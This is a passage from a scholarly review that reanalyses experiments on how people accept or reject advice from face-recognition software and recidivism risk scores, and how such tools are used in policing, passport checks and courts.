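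This may explain an odd result in the thesis. On hard profiles, the misleading machine's average influence was −0.08, which suggests that people moved away from its advice, yet their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure for the profiles.

### Accuracy before and after the advice

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in each group, before and after participants saw the software's suggestions.

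| | No advice | Right 95% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy face pairs | 67 → 67 | 71 → 80 | 69 → 66 | 64 → 61 |
| Hard face pairs | 57 → 57 | 58 → 65 | 55 → 56 | 54 → 38 |
| Easy profiles | 82 → 82 | 83 → 88 | 79 → 79 | 71 → 58 |
| Hard profiles | 54 → 54 | 69 → 73 | 63 → 63 | 54 → 39 |

Accurate software helped participants in all four cases, but they were still much less accurate than the software. On hard face pairs, 65 per cent of their final answers were correct, compared with about 95 per cent if they had copied every suggestion. Misleading software made participants substantially less accurate in every case except the easy face pairs, where they left 87 per cent of their answers unchanged.

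With 20 people in each group, small changes could be due to chance. Estévez Almenzar ran an analysis of variance, a test that compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them. The scatter in her results implies a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points for each change on faces and ±5 for each change on profiles. The 3-point losses on easy faces and the 4-point gain on hard profiles are within these margins. The 16-point loss on hard faces and the 13- and 15-point losses on profiles are well outside them.

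In the same analysis, difficulty changed the software's effect on accuracy for faces but not for profiles. The misleading software lowered people's accuracy by 3 points on easy faces and 16 on hard ones, and by 13 points on easy profiles and 15 on hard ones. The thesis presents difficulty as a strong influence in both domains, but these figures support that only for faces.

Software that was right half the time barely changed participants' accuracy, because the good and bad changes they made to their answers cancelled out. On hard face pairs, they moved towards its suggestions in 23 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for the accurate software.

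### Whether bad advice harms more than good advice helps

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that on difficult tasks, inaccurate software misleads people more than accurate software helps them. The thesis extends this conclusion to the prediction of reoffending, including the easy profiles. The raw changes seem consistent with this, since hard faces show a loss of 16 points with inaccurate software and a gain of 7 with accurate software.

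But on easy profiles, the misleading software could spoil about four times as large a share of answers as the accurate software could correct. Participants with accurate software initially got 83 per cent of answers right, so it could correct at most the remaining 17 per cent. Those with misleading software initially got 71 per cent right, and it could spoil any of these answers.

A fairer comparison divides each change by the share of answers that the software could have changed in that direction. Let *h* be the share of first answers that were right, and assume that people's errors are independent of the software's. The accurate software then gave correct advice after a wrong first answer in (1 − *h*) × 0.95 of all cases. The misleading software gave wrong advice after a right first answer in *h* × 0.95 of all cases. For hard faces, 0.07 / (0.42 × 0.95) = 18 per cent of the wrong answers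 that could have been corrected were corrected, and 0.16 / (0.54 × 0.95) = 31 per cent of the right answers that could have been misled were misled. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports these shares, which are calculated here from the published averages.

| | Wrong answers corrected by the accurate software | Right answers spoiled by the misleading machine |
|---|---|---|
| Easy face pairs | 33% | 5% |
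| Hard face pairs | 18% | 31% |
| Easy profiles | 31% | 19% |
| Hard profiles | 14% | 29% |

The claim holds for the hard faces and hard profiles, but not for the easy ones. On easy faces, the difference is large and in the opposite direction. The thesis states that the misleading machine also had the greater effect on easy profiles, but this reflects how many more correct answers there were for its advice to turn wrong.

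The assumption of independent errors matters little here, because the accurate software was nearly always right and the misleading machine nearly always wrong. However much the errors overlapped, the share corrected on hard faces would stay between 17 and 19 per cent, and the share misled between 30 and 33 per cent. Chance is a bigger problem. Given the margins of error above, the difference on hard faces is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Chance could well explain the difference on hard profiles, and could easily explain the one on easy profiles.

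The results for software that was right half the time also count against a general rule. If people had accepted its good and bad advice at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points on hard faces and 7 on hard profiles. Instead, it rose by 1 point on hard faces and did not change on hard profiles. These gaps are only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but they suggest the asymmetry may depend on getting a long run of bad advice rather than apply to each piece separately.

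Researchers can measure these shares directly if they have each person's answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two such measures. The first is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Estévez-Almenzar and her co-authors have published their data on face matching, so anyone could calculate both measures for the participants in that study.

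That count could also show how people treat the rare mistakes of accurate software, which can't be worked out from the published averages. The accurate software gave each participant one or two wrong suggestions about faces, or 20 to 40 in a group of 20 people. A police force would probably notice within days that a system was wrong 95 per cent of the time, but occasional errors from a reliable system are a lasting problem. People might accept these errors more readily than those of the misleading software, because the reliable system has usually agreed with them.

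### Recognising a bad machine

After the last case, participants rated how useful the software had been. On easy face pairs, they rated the accurate software highest and the misleading software lowest, and the ratings of all three versions differed clearly. The ratings did not differ significantly on hard face pairs, or on profiles at either level of difficulty.

The paper and the thesis describe different questions for this survey, though they report the same pattern for faces. In the paper, participants said whether the suggestions had helped them, for example when they were unsure or a picture was blurry. In the thesis, they said whether the AI had given good suggestions and made them more confident, among other things. Neither version included a question about how often the software had been right.

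Ratings of usefulness can depend on how much help people felt they needed. Participants rated the accurate software significantly higher on hard profiles than on easy ones, although it was equally accurate on both. Estévez Almenzar cites a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people lost more trust in a model when it failed at simple tasks than when it failed at difficult ones. People who find a pair of faces almost impossible to judge may therefore forgive software that gets the pair wrong and still rate it as useful.

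Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why hard cases make bad software difficult to recognise. Without feedback, a participant can notice only how often the software agrees with her. If she is right with probability *h* and the software with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

If *h* is 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever *a* is, so someone who is right half the time will agree equally often with excellent and terrible software. Based on their first answers in these experiments, participants would have agreed with the accurate software on about 21 of the 30 easy face pairs and with the misleading software on about 11. On the hard pairs, they would have agreed on about 17 and 14, a difference few people would notice.

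This explanation fits the easy profiles less well. Participants would have agreed with the accurate software on about 12 of the 15 and with the misleading software on about 5, but their ratings did not reflect this clear difference. Estévez Almenzar attributes this to familiarity. People recognise faces every day, but few have ever estimated a stranger's risk of violence. A participant who disagrees with the software about ten of 15 prisoners can conclude that either the software or her own judgement is poor, and without experience she has little reason to trust her judgement.

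This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of familiarity, because the two tasks also differed in the number of cases, the number of possible answers and the kind of judgement. Participants chose from five risk bands, so a participant might not notice that her "30 to 49 per cent" and the software's "50 to 85 per cent" fell on opposite sides of the 50 per cent threshold. A high estimate can also seem reasonable even if the prisoner did not reoffend.

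People can also misjudge their own reliance. According to the thesis, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that people who used software to categorise text thought it helped more with the difficult parts of the work, but relied on it more for the easy parts. A police force that asks its detectives whether they find a face recognition system useful will therefore learn little about how they treat its mistakes.

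### One answer for every case

The mix of cases makes all these results harder to interpret. In both sets of faces, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, so someone who always answered "Yes" would have scored 80 per cent. In both sets of profiles, 13 of the 15 people had not reoffended violently, so someone who always chose a low risk would have scored 87 per cent and earned the bonus. Of the eight groups with accurate or misleading software, only the two that had accurate software on easy cases finished at or above these scores, and none of the control groups did.

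Estévez Almenzar chose the mix of profiles to resemble Catalonia, where 21.1 per cent of people reoffended after serving their first sentence but only 5 per cent did so violently. Even so, two in 15 profiles is 13 per cent, more than twice the real rate of violent reoffending.

This mix also limited what the software could show people. The accurate software had an AUC of 0.7 on the profiles, which Estévez Almenzar chose to match RisCanvi. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people who reoffend above people who don't. If the software made one error in 15 and used a single cut-off, the error must have been about one of the two reoffenders, because an error about anyone else would have left the AUC at 0.92 or more. The accurate software must therefore have rated 14 of the 15 people as unlikely to reoffend, including one who did. By the same reasoning, the misleading software, with an AUC of 0.3,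 must have rated 14 of the 15 as likely to reoffend.

Participants may thus have been responding to software that gave nearly every profile the same answer, rather than to software that detected or missed signs of danger. This could also explain why people with accurate software did better even before they saw its suggestion for a case. On hard profiles, their first answers were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who never saw suggestions. In the reoffending experiments in Estévez Almenzar's next chapter, participants' first answers were about equally accurate over the first five profiles and then diverged according to which software they had. She suggests that people learned how to do the task from accurate software, but they may have learned only that "unlikely" was usually the answer.

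In either case, comparing answers before and after each suggestion misses part of the software's effect. Compared with the control group, participants with accurate software finished 19 points higher on hard profiles, and those with misleading software finished 15 points lower. By this measure, good advice helped slightly more than bad advice harmed, the reverse of the result above. But the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, so neither result is reliable.

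Most of the face pairs showed the same person and only six showed different people, so at least 22 of the misleading machine's 28 or 29 wrong suggestions were that two photographs of one person showed different people. A detective who made that mistake would miss a suspect. Participants could wrongly accept a match only on the six pairs of different people, so the drop from 54 to 38 per cent is weak evidence of how often people confirm a false match because software suggested it.

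The hard pairs may also have made bad advice more convincing than it would usually be. Estévez Almenzar had selected pairs that people misjudged, and most of these showed one person who looked like two different people. Misleading advice that the photographs showed different people therefore matched what participants saw, while accurate advice contradicted it.

The thesis also lists its reliance on two particular face recognition models as a limitation, because other models may fail on different faces. Estévez Almenzar wants future experiments to involve forensic analysts, parole officers and police.

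### Testing whether professionals do better

Lai and colleagues found that predicting reoffending was the most common task in the experiments they surveyed, so there are many results for laypeople. It is much less clear whether a prison psychologist would recognise bad advice that laypeople miss. If participants could not tell the machines apart on easy profiles because the task was unfamiliar, psychologists who assess prisoners every week should be able to. But unless they knew why the software was wrong, they would probably struggle too on cases that professionals get right only half the time, because their agreement with the advice would be no guide to whether it was correct.

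A study could test whether people can tell good advice from bad by giving professionals and laypeople the same closed cases with the same advice. The cases would need known outcomes, and the advice would need to be wrong equally often in both directions. For face recognition, that means as many false matches as missed matches. Otherwise, an officer who distrusted every match would appear to be good at spotting errors.

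The researchers should then compare the share of wrong answers that good advice corrected with the share of right answers that bad advice made wrong. Suppose these shares are 40 and 30 per cent for laypeople, and 20 and 10 per cent for psychologists. The psychologists rely on the software less, but the difference between the shares is 10 percentage points in both groups, so by this measure they are no better than laypeople at telling good advice from bad. They would be better at it if their shares were 40 and 10 per cent.

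Groups of 20 would be too small. If answers varied as much as they did on hard faces, a study would need about 45 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share misled, and about 75 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share corrected. Recruiting 75 forensic examiners or prison psychologists would be expensive but feasible if several countries took part.

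Agreement rates alone would not show whether AI advice improves decisions. In Campagner (2026), medical specialists, sub-specialists and trainees used AI to interpret scans. They and the AI agreed up to 81 per cent of the time, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied considerably. The effect was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, the participants' strong tendency to stick to their first opinions reduced the possible benefit.

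The cases should also resemble a professional's files. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that laboratory studies give participants only information that is relevant to risk and has the same form in every case. A psychologist given only 23 items cannot use what she has learned from interviews, which may be her best way to notice that a score is wrong. But real files also contain vivid, irrelevant details that could lead her to reject a good score. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give some professionals the 23 items and others the complete file.

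Half of the professionals should see the advice before giving any answer, as detectives do in practice. The researchers could not then count how often these professionals changed their minds, but they could compare accuracy on the same cases with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice.

Errors would still have to be more common in the experiment than at work, which could make the professionals more suspicious than usual. To check, researchers could give three groups software that is wrong in 20, 10 and 5 per cent of cases respectively, and see whether the groups that see fewer errors accept a larger share of them.

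## How people use face recognition results, in experiments and in policing

The Barcelona experiments provide only weak evidence of how often people confirm a false match because software suggested it. Other researchers have tested this more directly by showing participants photographs of two different people wrongly labelled as the same person.

### Wrong answers on the screen

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated the work of an officer who supervises electronic passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent wrong and 20 per cent unresolved. They rotated the labels between participants, so the same pairs appeared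 with right labels for some participants and wrong labels for others.

In the first experiment, participants were told to ignore the labels. In the second, they were told that most labels were right but some were wrong, and were asked to check every pair carefully. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore labels, same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
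| Told to ignore labels, different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Told to check labels, same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Told to check labels, different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

The last row matters most to someone facing arrest. Participants who were checking the labels accepted two strangers as one person 52 per cent of the time when the label was "same", and 31 per cent of the time when it was "unresolved". The wrong label therefore seems to have caused a false match in roughly one case in five. This estimate is rough because each of the 30 students saw only three pairs of strangers with a wrong label.

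The third experiment more closely resembled working with reliable software. Participants received feedback on the first 70 pairs and saw no wrong labels until the last 70, by which time they had seen 112 correct ones. In the last 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones when the photographs showed the same person, and 39 points lower when they showed different people. The second figure depends on a single wrongly labelled pair per participant, but it fits the idea that people check less after a long run of correct results, as police with good software would have.

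In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) investigated why labels have this effect. Fysh and Bindemann's participants might have looked at the label instead of the faces, or they might have studied the faces just as closely but needed less resemblance to answer "same". Howard and colleagues analysed the answers of 343 volunteers to 12 difficult pairs. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others read that a computer or a person had already judged each pair. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half.

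Volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the pairs of strangers labelled "same", 17 per cent of those labelled "different" and 19 per cent of those without a label. When both photographs showed one person, they accepted 72, 66 and 70 per cent. The label "same" therefore went with more correct matches and more false ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates a person's ability from her readiness to say yes. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs she accepts, *F* is the share of different-person pairs she accepts, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

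*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means a volunteer is better at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and a higher *c* means she needs more resemblance before she answers "same". Howard and colleagues found no clear difference in *d*′, which was 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with "different". But *c* rose from 0.05 with "same" to 0.27 with "different". The volunteers seem to have told the pairs apart about equally well under both labels, but to have required more resemblance when the label was "different".

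A detective could therefore examine two photographs carefully and still be swayed by the software, and a log of the time she spent on each pair would not reveal this. It also made no difference whether the volunteers thought the label came from a person or a computer, although 18 per cent said they distrusted other people to identify a face and only 8 per cent distrusted computers.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that, in a modified version of this task, people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. A blurred still from a shop camera also gives the detective less to see, so she may rely more on the software when the image is poor.

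### Guidance on real and synthetic faces

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 295 people tried to tell 40 software-generated faces from 40 real ones. Each face came with guidance attributed to AI or to other people. The researchers had made up the guidance, and it was right exactly half the time.

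Participants followed the guidance 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 43 per cent when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used it strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the guidance would have produced a similar pattern. In an earlier study without guidance, people classified such faces correctly 67 per cent of the time, so their answers would have matched right guidance 67 per cent of the time and wrong guidance 33 per cent. Participants who saw the guidance agreed with it more often than that, by 9 percentage points when it was right and 10 when it was wrong. It seems to have swayed them about equally in both cases, as it did Howard's volunteers, and their overall accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the earlier study.

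Among people who thought the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The guidance was no better than chance, so it is unsurprising that participants who said they had always used it were right less often (62 per cent of the time) than those who said they had not used it (70 per cent).

This task differs from identification because the participant examines one face for signs that software made it, while the detective must decide whether two photographs of real people show the same man. Skill at spotting synthetic faces would not help her reject an innocent lookalike, whose face is real.

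### Help from a fairly accurate system

Police would not knowingly buy software that was wrong half the time. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments using an openly available face recognition model that was right for about 93 per cent of the face pairs.

In the first, 94 people judged 192 pairs in four blocks, one of them without advice. The same system gave the advice in the other three, but people read that its accuracy was 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown. Advice clearly improved their accuracy when the system's stated accuracy was 95 per cent or unknown, but the gain with a stated 70 per cent could have been due to chance. The three blocks with advice did not differ clearly from one another, so there is little evidence that people adjusted their reliance to the stated figure.

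The second experiment varied how often the two photographs in a pair showed different people. The 78 participants judged three blocks of pairs, and the share showing different people was 50 per cent in one block, 10 per cent in another and 5 per cent in the third. Overall accuracy did not clearly change, but participants were more inclined to answer "match" when such pairs were rare. The experiment is only a weak test of whether reviewers miss rare impostors, because the software made only one false match in each of the 10 and 5 per cent blocks.

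In the third experiment, 75 people saw the system's answer either alone or with a similarity percentage. The percentage improved accuracy by about 1 per cent and made people more certain of their answers, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. The system's mistakes tended to have similarity values close to its cut-off, but people apparently did not treat such values as a warning.

People did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice in all three experiments, and were 19 per cent less accurate in the first. But Kokje and colleagues used the system's real mistakes, so the wrong advice always came with the same 14 pairs, which people may find difficult even without advice. Fysh and Bindemann avoided this problem by rotating the labels.

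On average, people with advice were no more accurate than the system alone. In the first experiment, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants did better than the system in each block, including 30 in the block without advice. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who did well with a simulated system also tended to match faces well without it.

Kokje and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study in which Carragher and Hancock gave people two simulated systems of very different accuracy. The accurate system improved their performance, while the inaccurate one left it about the same as without help. Participants relied more on the accurate system even when they weren't told its accuracy, so they could partly tell a good system from a bad one. They still did significantly worse when a particular piece of advice was wrong.

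### Lookalikes from a large database

All of these experiments used separate faces or pairs, but the detective's candidates come from a search. Suppose one man in 10,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool her. She would rarely meet such a man among randomly chosen strangers, but a database of a million men would contain about 100 of them, and a good search will put them at the top of her list.

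White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with Australian passport staff, who use face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to say whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, to pick the right photograph.

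The 24 ordinary passport officers, who check about 60 lists a day at work, were right on 48 per cent of the lists, the same as a group of 48 untrained people. The officers' accuracy was unrelated to their time in the job, which averaged eight years. Someone who always answered "not on the list" would have been right on 50 per cent of the lists but would have caught no fraud.

Seven specialist examiners scored 69 per cent. They overlooked the applicant about as often as the other participants did, but when he was on the list they picked the wrong person 20 percentage points less often. For an innocent person on a police list, avoiding wrong picks matters more than avoiding misses. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognizers did better than examiners, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

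In a companion experiment with students, the photographs of adult applicants were taken nearly ten years apart, so ageing helps to explain why people missed genuine matches. They also picked strangers from lists that did not contain the applicant. Ageing cannot explain those errors, which White and colleagues attribute to the lookalikes that software can find in a huge database. In an earlier experiment with arrays of ten faces, people erred 30 per cent of the time, but the faces came from a much smaller collection and the photographs were taken on the same day.

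Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2015, and a modern system would more often put the right person first. But when the right person is not in the database, a better search may find closer lookalikes. White and colleagues also showed the candidates in random order, so staff could not use the software's ranking. Rankings can mislead people, however. Pearson and colleagues cite research on fingerprint searches in which examiners made more false matches near the top of the list and missed more genuine ones further down.

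### A police search in Italy

Italian police use a system called SARI Enterprise, described in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). An officer uploads an image, typically from a security camera, and the software compares it with a police database of more than 10 million images. It always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity and each with a percentage, and never reports a "match". The officer can open any candidate beside the original image, and is supposed to decide only after going through the whole list. Police are sometimes told to disregard the percentages.

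Naser and colleagues tested a copy of this procedure on 180 untrained people. Each participant saw a face for five seconds and then searched ten lists of 50 candidates. Half of the lists included that person. Participants could open the original face beside any candidate, as the police can. Some saw several candidates together in a grid, some saw four in a column, and others saw one at a time.

When the person was not on the list, participants who used the grid still picked somebody 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the other two layouts. The similarity percentages had no clear effect on accuracy, whether or not the researchers told participants to ignore them. This was a laboratory study with a limit of three and a half minutes per list and some computer-generated faces, so it does not show how often Italian officers make such mistakes.

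The experiment makes it possible to work out how much the base rate could matter. With the grid, participants picked the culprit from 63 per cent of the lists that included him, and a wrong person from about 15 per cent of those lists. If people with the same error rates carried out 1,000 searches and the culprit were on half of the lists, as in the experiment, they would pick about 317 culprits and 217 innocent people. If he were on only a fifth of the lists, they would pick about 127 culprits and 255 innocent people. The share of wrong picks would rise from 41 to 67 per cent, even though the reviewers were just as good at the task.

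Passport offices face an even lower base rate. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. If she wrongly picked somebody from 5 per cent of the other lists, she would raise about 20 false alarms for every fraudulent application.

### From candidate to suspect

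A detective who picks a face from the list of candidates is supposed to treat it as a lead and look for other evidence. An experiment that ends with the pick leaves out this safeguard. Other evidence can clear an innocent person, but it can also change how the detective sees that person's face.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 people compare a culprit's face with three candidates in each of two simulated searches. They randomly assigned the candidates biographical details in one search and software confidence scores in the other. Participants thought the candidate whose details suggested guilt, or who had the high score, looked most like the culprit. They also most often misidentified the candidate with the suggestive details as the culprit.

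The high scores had an effect here, unlike Naser's percentages. This may be because Naser's percentages came from a real comparison of the faces, so they usually favoured candidates who already looked the most similar. Random scores could lead people to choose a face they would not otherwise have chosen.

*Verifying unfamiliar identities* found a similar effect of names in four experiments. People who had just seen two matching names were more likely to decide that two faces matched, even when the researchers had told them not to rely on the names. Matching expiry dates or object names did not have this effect.

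These results make it risky to count the detective's comparison as separate evidence if she has already read the candidate's file. Suppose he has two convictions for robbery. Knowing this may make his face look more like the robber's to her, and she will then report the convictions and the resemblance as two separate reasons to suspect him. She could avoid this by comparing the faces before she opens the file.

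An eyewitness may not provide an independent check either. If the software picked an innocent man because he looks like the robber, a witness may pick him from photographs for the same reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that a witness picks the real robber 80 per cent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time. If ordinary police work led to the suspect, the identification multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 80/5, or 16. If a face search led to him, the identification may multiply the odds by only 80/40, or 2. An alibi, or a phone record that places him elsewhere, does not depend on his appearance.

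Real decisions also have consequences that these experiments lack, and some reviewers have more time than the participants did. Howard and colleagues note that a forensic examiner can spend weeks or months on a set of images, while a border officer may have seconds.

### Passport gates and live alerts

Some evidence about errors outside the laboratory comes from passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph while an officer monitors the results. Fysh and Bindemann cite guidance from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that allows one officer to watch up to seven gates. Frontex projected in 2015 that the gates would accept an impostor on 0.1 per cent of occasions and reject 5 to 10 per cent of genuine travellers. British inspectors reported that gates rejected large numbers of genuine travellers and accepted some obvious mismatches, including men with women's passports.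 These reports date from before 2018 and concern older software. They also don't show how many of the gates' errors the officers caught.

If gates reject many genuine travellers, the officer learns that a rejected traveller is seldom an impostor. Suppose that one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the gates reject 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 travellers, the gates would reject about 500 genuine ones and at most one impostor. Howard and colleagues warn that people in the officer's position may get used to explaining rejections away and overruling the software. An officer who did so would almost always be right, but might let through the one impostor the gates had caught.

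Live face recognition by police has a similar base-rate problem. A camera scans people in the street, and the software alerts an officer when somebody resembles a person on a watchlist. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past, ten of them are on the list, and the software detects nine. If it also wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others, there will be about ten false alerts, more than half of the total. The officer has to compare the faces quickly and, like Fysh and Bindemann's participants, already knows the software's result.

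Unlike the detective, the officer can stop the man and ask who he is. She may learn within minutes whether the alert was right, but if it was wrong, she will already have stopped an innocent man. If she dismisses the alert, she will probably never find out whether it was right. A police force could therefore report how many of its stops involved the right person without knowing how many genuine matches its officers had dismissed.

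### What it would take to measure errors in police work

In the wrongful arrest in Detroit that Green discusses, a false match passed every human check between the search and the arrest, so these checks do not always catch errors.

The number of known wrongful arrests does not show how often arrests that follow a face search are wrongful. Ten wrongful arrests would be 1 per cent of 1,000 such arrests, but only 0.01 per cent of 100,000. The number of known cases is also probably too low, because someone without an alibi will struggle to expose a false match, and nobody can challenge a search that the police never mention.

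Besides the share of wrong candidates that officers confirm, a suspect or a judge would want to know how many of the candidates that officers confirm are wrong. The second figure depends heavily on how often the culprit is in the database at all, as the calculation with Naser's results shows. To estimate both, a police force would need to record, for every search:

- the image, the candidates and their ranks and scores, including for searches that led nowhere;
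- what the officer already knew about each candidate;
- whom she confirmed or rejected, and whether a second officer agreed without knowing her answer;
- what other evidence the police had before any arrest;
- how the case ended, including any later proof that the suspect was innocent.

The logs that the AI Act requires police to keep would probably cover much of the first item, but not how a case ended. In some cases, even complete records would not show whether the match was correct, because neither a dropped charge nor a conviction settles that question.

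Tests with known answers could fill part of this gap. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff see at work. A police force could also search for volunteers who are not in its database, so that every candidate would be wrong. It would stop each test before anyone acted on the result. If officers confirmed no candidates in 200 such searches, the force could be fairly confident that they pick an innocent person in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of searches of that kind.

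## How risk scores change decisions, in experiments and in courts and prisons

The psychologist in the opening example has to estimate a prisoner's risk and then weigh it against the possible benefits of leave for him. A score is meant to help with the estimate, but it might also change how much weight she gives the risk. Researchers have tried to separate these effects in experiments, mostly with laypeople. Court and prison records show what officials decided, but seldom their reasons.

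### Estimating a risk and weighing it

Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score improves people's estimates without changing their priorities. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption on 2,140 American online workers. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, whom a court can jail or release. The others considered applications for government home improvement loans, where officials want both to limit defaults and to help people on low incomes.

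Three quarters of the participants only made decisions, each about roughly 30 defendants or applicants, and the rest only estimated risk, each for about 40. The tasks were separated because asking people to estimate the risk just before they decided would have drawn their attention to it and spoiled the comparison. Only some participants in each group saw a risk score, given as a probability in steps of 10 per cent. For each defendant or applicant, the researchers treated the average estimate as the risk perceived by those who made decisions.

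The score made the estimates more accurate in both settings. It also changed the link between perceived risk and jail. If *r* is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, the logarithm of the odds that a participant would jail a defendant was

−2.74 + 0.60*r* without the score, and −3.88 + 0.87*r* with it.

Participants who saw the score were more lenient than those who did not when the perceived risk was below about 42 per cent, and harsher when it was above. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, seeing the score lowered the chance of jail from about 28 to 22 per cent. At a perceived risk of 60 per cent, it raised the chance from about 70 to 79 per cent. Overall, participants who saw the score jailed slightly fewer people, 42.1 per cent instead of 44.5.

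In the loan experiment, seeing the score lowered the average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate rose slightly, from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15 per cent if the score had changed only the estimates. They conclude that seeing the score also made people less willing to accept any given level of risk.

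A simpler explanation is that the people who made decisions may have given the score little attention, because they had no bonus for accuracy, while those who made estimates could earn up to a dollar extra for it. If the deciders went on thinking the loans were as risky as before, they would have rejected about as many as before, as they did. The researchers would have mistaken this for a new aversion to risk, because they assumed the deciders shared the lower estimates of the people who were paid to be accurate.

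The steeper line for defendants is open to a similar doubt. Without a score, people probably disagree more about how dangerous a defendant is, so the average estimate is a poor guide to what each person thought, and this flattens the line. Showing everybody the score should bring their estimates closer together, which would make the line steeper even if nobody gave risk more weight.

The experiment is good evidence that better estimates can fail to lead to the expected decisions, but weaker evidence about why. Participants couldn't have explained why themselves, because those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't, even though their decisions followed risk more closely.

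Risk scores can also shift professionals' hypothetical decisions. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

### Answering before or after seeing the score

Many of the experiments described so far, including those of Estévez Almenzar, asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, but officials at work often see the score first. Psychologists would expect the order to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

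Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested whether it matters if people see a risk score with the case or only after making their own prediction. They showed 531 American online workers short descriptions of 40 people sentenced by Pennsylvania's courts. For each person, participants estimated the likelihood of a new arrest within three years and predicted whether one had happened. The true rearrest rate was 42 per cent. For the first 14 cases, participants saw no score but learned the outcome. For the next 25, they saw a score but did not learn the outcome. About half saw the score together with the description, while the rest answered both questions before seeing the score and could then revise their answers.

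| | Score shown at once | Own answer first, then the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the final estimate and the score | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Final yes-or-no answers that differed from the tool's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Final yes-or-no answers that were right | 57.4% | 57.6% |

People who saw the score at once ended up further from it than people who first gave their own estimate, the opposite of what anchoring would have produced. Before the second group saw the score, their estimates were 18.8 points away from it. Seeing the score at once therefore seems to have brought estimates about 2.7 points closer to it, and seeing it afterwards 5.5 points closer. Perhaps being asked on a second screen whether they want to revise their answer prompts people to change something. Whatever the cause, experiments that collect a first answer may overstate how far a score moves the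 estimates of someone who reads it along with the file.

The order made no difference to the yes-or-no answers, but it may still affect how well people use a tool. Guo and colleagues dispute that the two arrangements are alike. They calculated how well an ideal user could have done in each, found that the results differed, and concluded that people who answered first came closer to relying on the tool as an ideal user would. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, people who first recorded their own estimates also predicted more accurately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses Fogliato's data on 1,983 of the offenders to compare giving people advice with combining separate answers from people and the model.

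The score influenced participants' probability estimates more than their yes-or-no answers. On average, participants who answered before seeing the score then moved their estimates 37 per cent of the way towards it. They changed only 10 per cent of their yes-or-no answers, which raised their agreement with the tool from 61.7 to 65.4 per cent. A study that asked only one of the two questions could therefore have reported either substantial influence or very little, depending on the question. Asking participants how often they had changed their minds would not have settled the matter, because they said they had revised about a third of their yes-or-no answers, more than three times the true figure.

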